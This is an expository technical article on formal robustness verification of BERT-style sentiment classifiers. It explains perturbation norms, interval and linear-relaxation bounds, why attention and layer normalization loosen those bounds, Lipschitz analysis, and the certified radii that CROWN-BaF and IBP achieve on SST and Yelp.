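# Certified robustness of BERT-style sentiment classifiers to small input perturbations

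## What a robustness certificate says about a sentiment classifier

A classifier has certified robustness at a particular input if a mathematical proof shows that no change of a stated kind and size to that input alters its answer. Researchers call the proof a certificate and the program that looks for one a verifier. The classifiers discussed here read a sentence, usually from a film or restaurant review, and label it positive or negative. They share the design of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018.

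Researchers want robustness proofs because neural networks sometimes change their answer after a trivial edit. A network that labels "This movie is delightful" as positive should give the same label to "This movie is enjoyable". Albarghouthi (2021) uses this pair to introduce robustness in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Nobody can define positive sentiment mathematically and prove a network correct against that definition, so verification aims to prove the weaker property that the label stays the same after small edits. If the classifier mislabels the original sentence, a certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong label to the edited versions the certificate covers.

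For a short list of replacement words, one could run the classifier on every variant. Most work on transformers instead concerns embedding-space perturbations, which are changes of limited size to the vectors that represent the words. These changes need not correspond to any real word, and there are infinitely many of them, so testing cannot cover them all.

### From sentence to label

BERT cuts a sentence into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special classification token in front. According to *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the network then adds three learned vectors at each position in this sequence: one for the word piece, one for its place in the order, and one that distinguishes the two texts when the input is a pair. The sum is the embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the base model and 1,024 in the large one. A stack of identical layers (12 in the base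 model, 24 in the large) then transforms these vectors.

Each layer has two parts, which BERT takes over from the transformer of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. The first is self-attention, which lets information pass between positions. Three linear maps turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The score between positions *i* and *j* is the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j*, divided by √d, where d is the length of those vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores at position *i* into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The output at position *i* is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked into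 matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The base model runs twelve of these operations side by side in every layer, under the name of attention heads, and joins their outputs.

The second part of the layer is a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. In the original transformer it computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. The function max(0, z), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After each of the two parts, the layer adds that part's input to its output and applies layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result with learned parameters.

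After the last layer, a pooling step reduces the sequence to one vector. BERT uses the final vector at the classification token, while other models average the vectors at all positions. A linear layer then computes one score for "positive" and one for "negative", and the model predicts the label with the higher score.

Most of these steps are easy to verify. Attention is harder because it multiplies quantities that all change when the input changes, and because a change at one position affects every other position within a single layer.

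### The inputs a certificate covers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, gave the problem the form that later work on transformers has mostly kept. Take a sentence of n positions that the classifier labels correctly, and choose a set P of positions to perturb. The allowed inputs are all sequences in which the embedding at each position in P lies within a distance ε of its original value, while every other embedding stays exactly as it was. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The verifier has to find

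δ(ε) = the minimum of [correct score − wrong score] over all allowed inputs.

If δ(ε) is greater than zero, no allowed input changes the label.

The changes allowed within a distance ε depend on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every entry of the embedding may move by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes of all entries, so an adversary may change one entry by ε or make smaller changes to many entries that total at most ε. For the same ε, the ℓ1 region sits inside the ℓ2 region, which sits inside the ℓ∞ region, and the regions differ greatly in size when the vectors are long. The small transformers that Shi and colleagues verified have vectors of 256 entries, so moving every entry by ε, which ℓ∞ allows, is a change of 16ε in ℓ2 and 256ε in ℓ1.

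A certificate at ε = 0.05 under ℓ∞ is a much stronger statement than one at ε = 0.05 under ℓ1, so radii under different norms are not directly comparable. Comparing models also requires care, because a network whose word vectors are all twice as long can have twice the certified radius without being any more robust. When Shi and colleagues use radii to rank the words of a sentence by importance, they divide each radius by the length of the original embedding.

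The number of perturbed positions matters just as much. Each position in P can be perturbed by up to ε, so adding a second word doubles the number of entries an adversary controls. It also increases the number of cases to check. A 32-word sentence has 32 ways to choose one position, while a 16-word sentence has 120 ways to choose two. Shi and colleagues ran their verifier on every choice and reported both the minimum and the average. The minimum applies to an adversary who picks the most sensitive word, and the average makes the classifier look more robust. A certificate for one perturbed position, the most common kind in this literature, does not cover an edit that changes two.

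These regions also correspond only loosely to language. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) concede in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that a ball around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words.

### Sound, complete, and why verifiers give up the second

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every input that is robust. A verifier must be sound for its certificates to prove anything, but verifiers for transformers usually give up completeness because it requires too much computation.

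Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The Reluplex algorithm skips most of these combinations in practice, and its designers used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. BERT's base model has 3,072 activation units in the feed-forward part of each layer, which makes 36,864 at every position across its 12 layers and more than 700,000 for a sentence of twenty word pieces. That count leaves out attention, where splitting into cases does not help in the same way because softmax and products of two variables are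 not piecewise linear.

So the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the true minimum margin δ(ε), which takes less computation than finding the minimum itself. If this bound is positive, the true minimum is also positive and the certificate is valid. If the bound is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive. Some allowed input may flip the label, or there may be no such input and the bound has too much slack, which is the gap between a computed bound and the true extreme value. Liu and colleagues call the second case a false alarm.

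"Not certified" is a much weaker finding than "not robust". Showing that a sentence is not robust requires finding an input inside the perturbation region that gets a different label. The true limit of a sentence's robustness lies between the largest ε that a verifier has certified and the smallest ε at which an attack has succeeded, and for transformers that interval can be wide.

### Two ways to compute a bound

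Two general methods supply most of these lower bounds, and an invented network with two neurons is enough to show how they differ. Let the input be a single number x, equal to 0 for the original sentence and free to move between −ε and ε. The two neurons compute

a = max(0, x + 1) and b = max(0, x),

and the margin is a − b + 0.2. At x = 0 the margin is 1.2. It stays at 1.2 for all positive x. For negative x it shrinks until it reaches 0.2 at x = −1, and there it remains however far x falls. The margin is never negative, so this classifier is robust at every ε.

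Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. For ε = 0.8, x + 1 and a both lie between 0.2 and 1.8, and b lies between 0 and 0.8. The lowest margin compatible with these ranges is 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.4, so IBP issues no certificate. This bound is too low because it combines the lowest a, at x = −0.8, with the highest b, at x = 0.8, and no single input produces both. Albarghouthi gives a more extreme example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1, because intervals do not record that two quantities depend on the same input.

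Linear relaxation encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions, so every bound remains a function of the classifier's input x until the last step. A ReLU whose input z is always positive or always negative is already linear and needs no approximation. If z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, the upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph over that range. Shi and colleagues use 0 as the lower line when the negative part of the range is longer and z otherwise, which keeps the enclosed area small.

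At ε = 0.8, neuron a is exactly x + 1 and b is at most 0.5x + 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.5x + 0.8. This lower bound is smallest at x = −0.8, where it equals 0.4. Because 0.4 is positive, it is a certificate, and here it happens to match the true minimum margin.

At ε = 1.5 the method fails. The input of a now ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, so a needs a lower line, and the rule gives x + 1. At x = −1.5 this line is at −0.5, although the neuron outputs 0. The neuron b is at most 0.5x + 0.75, so the margin is at least 0.5x + 0.45, which has a minimum of −0.3. This is a false alarm because the true minimum of the margin is 0.2.

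| ε | True minimum margin | Bound from IBP | Bound from linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

IBP certifies this network for every ε below 0.6 and linear relaxation for every ε below 1.2, although no ε changes the label. A different lower line helps a little. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for a ReLU. Albarghouthi describes a version with two parallel lines, whose slope would be 0.83 for the neuron a, and it raises the bound at ε = 1.5 from −0.3 to about −0.22. The best slope, 0.5, raises it to −0.05, which is still too low to certify the label. In a deep network the error also accumulates, because loose bounds in one layer widen the ranges that the next layer has to enclose.

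A real classifier has many input numbers instead of a single x, but the last step works the same way. The verifier produces a linear function that lies below the margin, with one list of coefficients for each perturbed position. It takes the function's value at the original sentence and subtracts ε times the size of each list. How size is measured depends on the perturbation norm. For ℓ1 perturbations, it is the largest absolute value in the list; for ℓ2, the Euclidean length of the list; and for ℓ∞, the sum of the absolute values. Each additional perturbed position adds another term to subtract. This calculation explains both the ordering of the norms and the effect of perturbing a second word, described above.

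### The benchmarks and the two ways of keeping score

Studies in this area often use two datasets, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and Yelp. SST consists of sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. Its binary version has 67,349 training examples, many of them sentence fragments, with 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. Yelp has 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews of businesses, each labelled positive or negative according to its star rating.

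Standard accuracy, the share of unperturbed test sentences a model classifies correctly, helps show what kind of model the certificates apply to. On binary SST, Devlin and colleagues reported 93.5% for BERT-base and 94.9% for BERT-large. The one- to six-layer transformers that Liu and colleagues verified in 2026 reach 82.3% to 83.2%.

Papers report robustness as one of two quantities, which are easy to confuse. The first is the certified radius of a single sentence, the largest ε for which a given verifier can prove that the sentence keeps its label. It is usually found by search. Liu and colleagues start at ε = 0.01, double it until the verifier fails, and then repeatedly halve the interval between the last success and the first failure. The result depends on the verifier as well as the model, which is why the two-neuron network had radii of both 0.6 and 1.2.

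Verified accuracy is the share of sentences in a test set that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust to every perturbation in a set fixed in advance.

Average certified radius and verified accuracy can rank two models differently. In an invented example, models A and B each classify four out of five test sentences correctly, for a standard accuracy of 80%. The certified radii of those four sentences are 0.30, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.04 for model A, and 0.11 each for model B. Model A has the higher average radius, 0.13 against 0.11, because of its one sentence at 0.30. But at a fixed ε of 0.10, only two of model A's correctly classified sentences have a large enough radius, which gives a verified accuracy of 40%. All four of model B's do, so its verified accuracy is 80%.

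Most work on verifying transformers reports certified radii, often over small samples. Shi and colleagues averaged the radii over ten correctly classified test sentences per model, and Liu and colleagues ran 140 single-word verification tasks per model. These figures are well suited to comparing two verifiers on the same network, but readers cannot use an average radius to work out what fraction of SST's 1,821 test sentences a classifier would label correctly and provably continue to label correctly under perturbation.

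## Mathematical analysis: why attention is harder to bound than convolution

A convolutional layer for text slides a small window along the sentence. With a window of three words, the output at position *i* is

W₋₁xᵢ₋₁ + W₀xᵢ + W₁xᵢ₊₁ + b,

where the x's are the vectors at three neighbouring positions. Training sets the matrices W and the bias b, and they stay the same for every sentence. The layer is therefore a linear map, and linear relaxation passes through it without slack, because substituting one linear function into another gives a third. In a network built from such layers, slack enters only at the activation functions between them (and at max-pooling steps, if the network has any). Each activation function takes a single number as its input, which makes it easy to enclose between two lines.

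Attention computes its weights from the sentence, so changing one word alters both the vectors and the weights that multiply them. An attention head multiplies perturbed quantities together at three points: a query by a key to get a score, an exponentiated score by the reciprocal of a sum to get a weight, and a weight by a value to get the output.

### What a product costs

To handle z = xy, a verifier needs one linear function below the product and another above it. Let lx and ux be the lowest and highest values that x can take, according to the bounds from earlier layers, and let ly and uy be the same for y. Shi and colleagues use these two planes:

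- lower plane: ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly
- upper plane: uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy

Subtracting the lower plane from the product leaves an expression that factorises:

xy − ly·x − lx·y + lx·ly = (x − lx)(y − ly).

Neither factor can be negative inside the ranges, so the plane never rises above the product and the bound is sound. The same expression gives the slack at each point, which is zero along the edges x = lx and y = ly and grows towards the opposite corner. For the upper plane, the slack is (x − lx)(uy − y). Shi and colleagues proved that no other plane leaves less volume between itself and the product, although a second lower plane, which touches the product at the opposite corner, leaves the same volume.

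If both ranges have half-width r, the slack is r·r = r² at the centre of the box and reaches its maximum, 2r·2r = 4r², at the far corner.

An attention score adds up many such products. Each query and key has 64 entries, both in BERT's base model (768 entries divided among 12 heads) and in the models of Shi and colleagues (256 among 4). The score is therefore the sum of 64 products divided by √64 = 8, so its slack is 8r² at the centre and at most 32r².

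For comparison, a ReLU whose input z ranges from −r to r has the linear upper bound 0.5z + 0.5r. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs zero, so the bound is too high by r/2.

| Half-width r | One product, centre | One product, maximum | Attention score, centre | Attention score, maximum | ReLU upper line at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
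| 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 0.5 |

The ReLU's slack grows in proportion to r, while the product's slack grows in proportion to r². A single product has a fifth of the ReLU's slack at r = 0.1 and twice the ReLU's slack at r = 1. Softmax then exponentiates the scores, so a score that is too high by 0.08 makes its exponential 8% too large, and a score that is too high by 8 makes it almost 3,000 times too large.

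These figures compare growth rates and do not show which part of a given network contributes more slack. A feed-forward layer has hundreds or thousands of activation units, and their errors also add up. But the bound on a ReLU is exact whenever its input stays on one side of zero, while the bound on a product is exact over its whole range only if one of the factors is constant.

For this reason, the first attention layer loosens the bounds less than later layers do. For a 32-word sentence, each head computes 1,024 scores. If an adversary perturbs one word, the only first-layer score in which both the query and the key vary is that word's score with itself, so the planes are exact for the other 1,023. After this layer, the vector at every position depends on the perturbed word, so in the second layer the planes are loose for all 1,024 scores.

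The intervals also tend to widen with depth as slack accumulates. If the half-width started at 0.1 and doubled at every layer, the slack of a score at the centre would rise from 0.08 in the first layer to 5.12 in the fourth. Products therefore add little slack while the intervals are narrow, but can become the main source of it once they widen.

Splitting into cases makes each ReLU exactly linear, but not a product. Halving the range of x only reduces the slack at the centre of each piece from r² to r²/2, and no finite number of splits removes it.

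The certificate's loss depends on how far the plane's minimum lies below the product's true minimum, which is not quite the same as the slack at a point. If x and y are both always positive, the lower plane has its minimum at (lx, ly), where it touches the product, so nothing is lost. If both range from −r to r, the plane's minimum is −3r² and the true minimum is −r². Interval arithmetic would give the exact minimum, −r², but it would lose the dependence on the input.

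### Splitting softmax into steps

Shi and colleagues bound softmax by splitting it into operations that are easy to bound. They exponentiate each score, sum the exponentials, take the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply it by the exponential of the score in question. That exponential is also a term in the sum, but a verifier that bounds the steps separately doesn't account for this dependence.

Take two words whose scores each lie between −1 and 1. The first word's weight is largest when its own score is 1 and the other is −1:

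e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) = 0.88.

If we compute a separate interval for each step, the numerator is at most e¹ = 2.72 and the sum is at least e⁻¹ + e⁻¹ = 0.74. The upper bound on the weight is then 2.72 / 0.74 = 3.69, even though the weight cannot exceed 1. The bound is too high because the calculation sets the first word's score to 1 in the numerator and to −1 in the denominator.

In a longer sentence the numerator is a smaller part of the sum, so the error shrinks. With 32 words and the same range of scores, the true maximum is 0.19 and separate intervals give a bound of 0.23. The error grows again when the range is wider. If the 32 scores can lie anywhere between −3 and 3, the true maximum is 0.93 and separate intervals give a bound of 12.6.

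Lines preserve more information than intervals, but they have a weakness of their own. For the exponential, Shi and colleagues use a tangent as the lower line and require it to stay positive over the whole range, since otherwise the sum could reach zero and its reciprocal would have no upper bound. For scores between −1 and 1, their rule puts the point of contact at −0.01, and the line is 0.99(s + 1.01). How well this works depends on how the two scores move:

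- If one score is always the negative of the other, the two lines add up to a constant 2.00. This matches the true minimum of the sum, where intervals give only 0.74.
- If the scores move independently, both can be −1 at once, and there each line has fallen to 0.0099. The lower bound on the sum is then 0.02, so its reciprocal could be as high as 50. The true maximum of the reciprocal is 1.36.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *GaLileo*, identify this splitting as the main limitation of earlier transformer verifiers and note that the resulting error accumulates over the layers. They write the weight of word *i* as 1 / Σ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ), where the sum runs over all words *j*. In the two-word example this is 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)). The difference s₂ − s₁ lies between −2 and 2, so the exact upper bound is 0.88, compared with the impossible 3.69 that splitting produces.

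Even an exact treatment of softmax leaves some slack if the verifier has only a separate interval for each score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proved that, in this situation, a weighted sum of softmax outputs always reaches its lowest value with every score at one end of its interval. With the other scores fixed, increasing one score either never lowers the weighted sum or never raises it, so one end of that score's interval gives a value at least as low as any point inside. This minimum is therefore the best lower bound that any sound method can get from the intervals alone.

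The intervals do not record how the scores move together. If the two words in the example had identical keys, their scores would always be equal and each weight would be exactly 0.5. But the best bounds the intervals can give on each weight are still 0.12 and 0.88.

Bounding the weights separately from the values they multiply causes a further loss. In tiny test cases with a single row of attention, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solved the softmax step exactly and measured the remaining gap, which averaged 0.205. Separate bounds on the values accounted for 0.157, and treating the scores as independent accounted for the other 0.048.

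### Dividing by a standard deviation

Convolutional networks commonly use batch normalization, which at test time divides by a constant stored during training and is therefore linear. Layer normalization computes its divisor afresh from every vector:

σ = √[ (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + s ],

where d is the number of entries, μ is their mean, and s is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To limit how large the normalized vector can become, a verifier needs a lower bound on σ, and for that it needs a lower bound on each square.

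The problem arises when a centred value xᵢ − μ can be either negative or positive, because its square can then be zero. A square root comes next, so the lower line must stay at or above zero across the range, and the only tangent to the square function that does so is the flat line at zero. The verifier therefore has to use zero as the term's lower bound, which no longer depends on the input.

Centred values average zero, so in most vectors some of them are small enough that a slight perturbation can push them across zero. Losing these terms barely reduces the lower bound on σ, because their squares were already small. As ε grows, larger values can cross zero too, and once all of them can, the lower bound is only √s.

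An invented vector shows how far this can be from the truth. It has 256 entries, half of them 1 and half −1, so σ is 1 apart from the tiny effect of s. An adversary can move the vector by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.1. Using nearly all of that distance on any one entry can push it past zero, so the lower bound on every square is zero. With s = 10⁻⁵, the lower bound on σ is 0.003 and the upper bound on 1/σ is 316.

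But the adversary cannot bring all the entries to zero at once. The vector has length 16, and after a change of 1.1 its length is still at least 14.9, so the true σ stays above 0.93 and 1/σ never exceeds about 1.07. The verifier multiplies the entire vector by its overestimate of 1/σ, so the next attention layer receives intervals that are hundreds of times too wide. That layer multiplies these intervals together, which squares the error. Shi and colleagues removed the division by σ from the models in their main experiments for this reason.

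### Every position depends on every other

In a convolutional network with a window of three, an output depends on three positions one layer back, five positions two layers back and seven positions three layers back. A single attention layer connects every position to all the others. This increases the computation needed for verification and loosens the bounds.

The tighter way to compute linear bounds works backwards. The verifier writes a neuron as a linear function of the step before and keeps substituting until only the word embeddings remain. Shi and colleagues call these steps sub-layers, and one transformer layer contains several. For every pair of sub-layers and every pair of positions, the verifier needs a matrix of coefficients that describes how the vector at one position in the later sub-layer depends on the vector at another position in the earlier one. With m sub-layers and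 n positions, the number of matrices grows in proportion to m²n².

A sentence of 32 words has 1,024 pairs of positions. For each pair, the verifier needs one matrix for the lower bound and one for the upper. If the vectors have 256 entries, each matrix has 65,536 coefficients, which makes 134 million coefficients in total for a single pair of sub-layers. With BERT's 768 entries, the total is 1.2 billion. Doubling the sentence length quadruples these totals.

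If each position depended only on itself, as in the feed-forward part of a transformer, 32 pairs would be enough. Shi and colleagues reduce the total to O(m²n) by carrying the bounds forward through attention as functions of only the perturbed words.

### No global limit on sensitivity

Lipschitz continuity gives another way to compare the two architectures, one that does not depend on any particular relaxation. A function is Lipschitz if, for some number K, changing the input by any distance changes the output by at most K times that distance. The smallest such K is the function's Lipschitz constant.

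Convolutional networks always have a Lipschitz constant. Under the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear map is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1. The product of the constants of successive layers is an upper bound for the whole network, so three convolutional layers with a constant of 2 each give at most 8.

A Lipschitz bound K on the class scores gives a certificate with little extra computation. If an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε moves the pair of scores by at most Kε, the margin between them changes by at most √2·Kε. With K = 8 and a margin of 4, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than 4 / (8√2) ≈ 0.35 can change the label.

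The certificate may be weak. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) point out in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants may not be a tight bound, and that computing a convolutional network's exact constant is NP-hard. Still, the product gives a finite bound for every convolutional network.

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. Their proof considers a position whose vector is zero. All its scores are then zero, so its weights are equal and its output is a plain average over the sentence. Moving the vector slightly away from zero shifts weight towards some positions. The output changes faster the further apart the other vectors are, because its rate of change contains the variance of the vectors, which has no upper limit.

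Even with fixed weights, an attention head's output can change arbitrarily fast as its input changes. For example, if a sentence has three positions holding the numbers x, c and −c, and every weight in the head is 1, then at x = 0 the first position's output is 0 and its rate of change with respect to x is (1 + 2c²)/3. This rate is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. With c = 10, raising x from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to about 5.8.

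The same paper proposes a replacement that does have a Lipschitz constant. The replacement bases each score on the squared distance between query and key instead of their dot product, and it uses the same matrix to compute queries and keys. Under the ℓ2 norm, the bound on its constant grows like √n·log n for a sentence of n positions.

The negative result depends on inputs of unlimited size, which a working transformer does not feed to its attention layers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs, although the constant depends on how large the set is. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) observe in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that layer normalization bounds the inputs by placing every vector on an ellipsoid whose size depends only on learned parameters.

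For n vectors of length at most R, attention's Lipschitz constant is provably at most C√n, where C depends on R and the weights. This growth rate is the best possible for sentences of moderate length. In a BERT model, the measured local constant grew roughly as n^(1/4) on ordinary text and as √n only on specially constructed inputs. Going from 16 to 256 word pieces would therefore double the constant for ordinary text and quadruple it in the worst case.

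A finite constant can still be far too large to certify anything. Castin and colleagues also showed that a bound valid for sentences of any length must grow exponentially with R², where R is the maximum Euclidean norm of the token vectors. In BERT's base model, a normalized vector of 768 entries has a norm of about 28 before the learned rescaling.

Researchers have since looked for tighter local bounds. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) lists several and notes that the bound for dot-product attention grows with sentence length and input size. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound that depends on how the attention weights are spread over the positions. This bound was tighter than the earlier ones in every head and layer of a large image transformer across 5,000 images.

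Layer normalization keeps the inputs to attention bounded, but can itself be extremely sensitive to small input changes. It is not Lipschitz without the constant s, because σ can be arbitrarily close to zero. Setting s = 10⁻⁵ gives it a finite but large Lipschitz constant, 316 before rescaling, which is the same factor as in the interval calculation above.

### Useful bounds around a single input

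A certificate only has to limit the difference between the output for the original input and the output for each perturbed version. This is a weaker requirement than even a local Lipschitz constant, which limits the difference between the outputs for any two inputs in a region. Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024) build their method on this distinction in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*.

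The change in an attention layer's output has two parts. The first is the change that would occur if the input vectors moved but the attention weights stayed fixed. With fixed weights, attention is a linear map, like convolution, so the largest possible change can be computed exactly as a singular value.

The second part comes from the change in the weights. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so it is enough to bound the change in the scores. If X is the original input, Γ the perturbation, and M the product of the query and key matrices, the scores change by

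(ΓMXᵀ + XMΓᵀ + ΓMΓᵀ) / √d.

The first two terms are linear in the perturbation. The last is quadratic, so its size is at most proportional to ε², and it has little effect when ε is small. The slack of the product planes is quadratic in the same way.

The resulting bound can be very tight. For one attention layer with its residual connection, Havens and colleagues compared it with the largest change a gradient-based attack could find and with an earlier bound based on a local Lipschitz constant.

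| ε (ℓ2) | Largest change found by attack | Bound of Havens and colleagues | Earlier local Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0286 | 0.0291 | 16.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.1427 | 0.1462 | 90.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.2860 | 0.2943 | 197.0 |

The true maximum lies between the attack's result and the bound, so at these sizes the bound is too high by at most 3%. The earlier bound is roughly 600 times larger. Tight bounds on how a small perturbation affects one attention layer are therefore possible even though attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

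This success depends on keeping the input vectors short, because the bound loosens as they grow. For their certified classifiers, Havens and colleagues replaced layer normalization with a step that shortens only vectors above a set length. They also constrained the weight matrices during training to keep the bound from growing too much from layer to layer.

Most of their experiments concern images, but they also certified small BERT-style classifiers with three or six layers and 64-dimensional vectors on SST. In these tests, ε limits the combined change to all the words in a sentence, whereas Shi and colleagues limit the change to each perturbed word separately.

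For a classifier trained in the ordinary way, this analysis gives neither a certified radius nor an estimate of how loose a verifier's bound will be. The slack of an attention score is 0.08 if r is 0.1 and 8 if r is 1, but r in the third or twelfth layer depends on the trained weights, the sentence, and the slack already accumulated. The effect on the final bound also depends on where in the region the linear function has its minimum. To find out how loose the bound is, researchers have to run a verifier on a trained model and compare its certified radii with the results of attacks.

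## Measured radii: the first verifiers on ordinarily trained transformers

Two verifiers supplied the first certified radii for transformers. Shi and colleagues published one in 2020, which later papers call CROWN-BaF. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues introduced the other, DeepT, in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021). CROWN-BaF is still the standard baseline for new verifiers, used by Zhang and colleagues (2024), Liu and colleagues (2026), and Huang, Wei and colleagues in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026).

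### How CROWN-BaF carries bounds through a transformer

CROWN-BaF extends CROWN, a verifier for feed-forward networks introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN works backwards, layer by layer, from the neuron it has to bound, replacing each neuron in the earlier layers with one of its two bounding lines. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line for neurons with a positive coefficient and the upper line for those with a negative coefficient. Huang and colleagues compare this to backpropagation, which also goes through the network in reverse to compute gradients during training.

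A verifier can also work forwards, bounding each neuron with a pair of linear functions of the input as it reaches that neuron, then using them to build the next layer's functions. This takes less computation but gives looser bounds. A small invented network shows why the bounds are looser. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let z = max(0, x), and let the next layer compute a = 2z and b = z. The output is a − b, which equals z and is never negative. The bounding lines for z are x from below and 0.5x + 0.5 from above.

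- Working forwards, a is at least 2x and b is at most 0.5x + 0.5. The output is therefore at least 1.5x − 0.5, which can be as low as −2.
- Working backwards, the verifier first simplifies a − b to 2z − z = z. Only then does it insert a line for z, so the output is at least x, which can be as low as −1.

The forward method has to use the lower line for one copy of z and the upper line for the other, while the backward method cancels the copies before using either line.

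Working backwards through attention is expensive, because the verifier needs coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues therefore use both directions, and the "BaF" in the name stands for "backward and forward". For a given ε and a given choice of perturbed words, the method runs as follows:

1. It treats the embeddings of all unperturbed words as constants and computes a range for every neuron, from the first step of the network to the last.
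2. In the feed-forward parts, it bounds each neuron by working backwards until it reaches the nearest earlier attention layer, or the input if there is none.
3. At an attention layer it switches to the forward direction. Every entry of every query, key and value already has a lower and an upper linear function of the perturbed embeddings. The verifier encloses each product of a query entry and a key entry between two planes and inserts these functions into the planes.
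4. It continues forwards through the exponential, the sum, the reciprocal and the remaining multiplications. At the end, every output of the attention layer has its own pair of linear functions of the perturbed embeddings, which the verifier stores.
5. When a later neuron's backward pass arrives at this attention layer, the verifier inserts the stored functions. This takes it straight to the input, past all the earlier layers.
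6. The last neuron is the margin between the two class scores. If its lower bound is positive, the sentence has a certificate at this ε.

The stored functions are small only if few words change. With embeddings of 256 entries, each function has 256 coefficients if one word can change and 8,192 if all 32 words of a sentence can. Shi and colleagues assume that few words change because an attack that nobody notices probably changes only a few.

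The verifier finds a certified radius by binary search over ε, repeating the whole calculation for each value it tries. It cannot reuse the bounds from one ε for a larger one, because every line and plane depends on the ranges of the neurons, which widen as ε grows. The verifier sometimes fails to certify robust inputs, but the reported radius is still valid because it is always a value at which the proof succeeded, and a certificate at one ε covers every smaller perturbation.

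### Radii for one, two and three layers

Shi and colleagues trained their transformers from scratch on SST and Yelp, without changing the training to make verification easier. The models have one to three layers, four attention heads, vectors of 256 entries and 512 units in each feed-forward part. Their layer normalization does not divide by the standard deviation. For each model, the researchers drew ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words. They perturbed one word at a time, computed a radius for every position, and averaged the radii first over positions and then over sentences.

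| Dataset | Layers | Standard accuracy | CROWN-BaF, ℓ1 | CROWN-BaF, ℓ2 | CROWN-BaF, ℓ∞ | IBP, all three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1 | 83.2% | 2.689 | 0.454 | 0.036 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SST | 2 | 83.5% | 1.969 | 0.315 | 0.024 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SST | 3 | 83.9% | 1.031 | 0.173 | 0.014 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Yelp | 1 | 91.5% | 1.809 | 0.483 | 0.043 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Yelp | 2 | 91.5% | 0.512 | 0.149 | 0.013 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
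| Yelp | 3 | 91.6% | 0.284 | 0.072 | 0.006 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The ℓ2 radius from CROWN-BaF is about 1,700 times the radius from IBP for the one-layer SST model and about 260 million times for the three-layer model, so the ratio grows by a factor of several hundred with each extra layer. IBP's radius for the three-layer model, 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, is too small to be useful. In single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, neighbouring numbers around 0.1 are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a change that small to an entry near 0.1 is lost in rounding.

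IBP's radius is also identical under all three norms. IBP keeps only a range for each entry. A single entry can move by at most ε under any of the norms, so IBP replaces all three regions with the same box. CROWN-BaF keeps the margin as a function of the embedding until the last step and can then use the region's actual shape.

This comparison is convincing even with only ten sentences. Both verifiers are sound and ran on the same networks, so the larger radius is the better result, and sampling error cannot explain a 1,700-fold difference.

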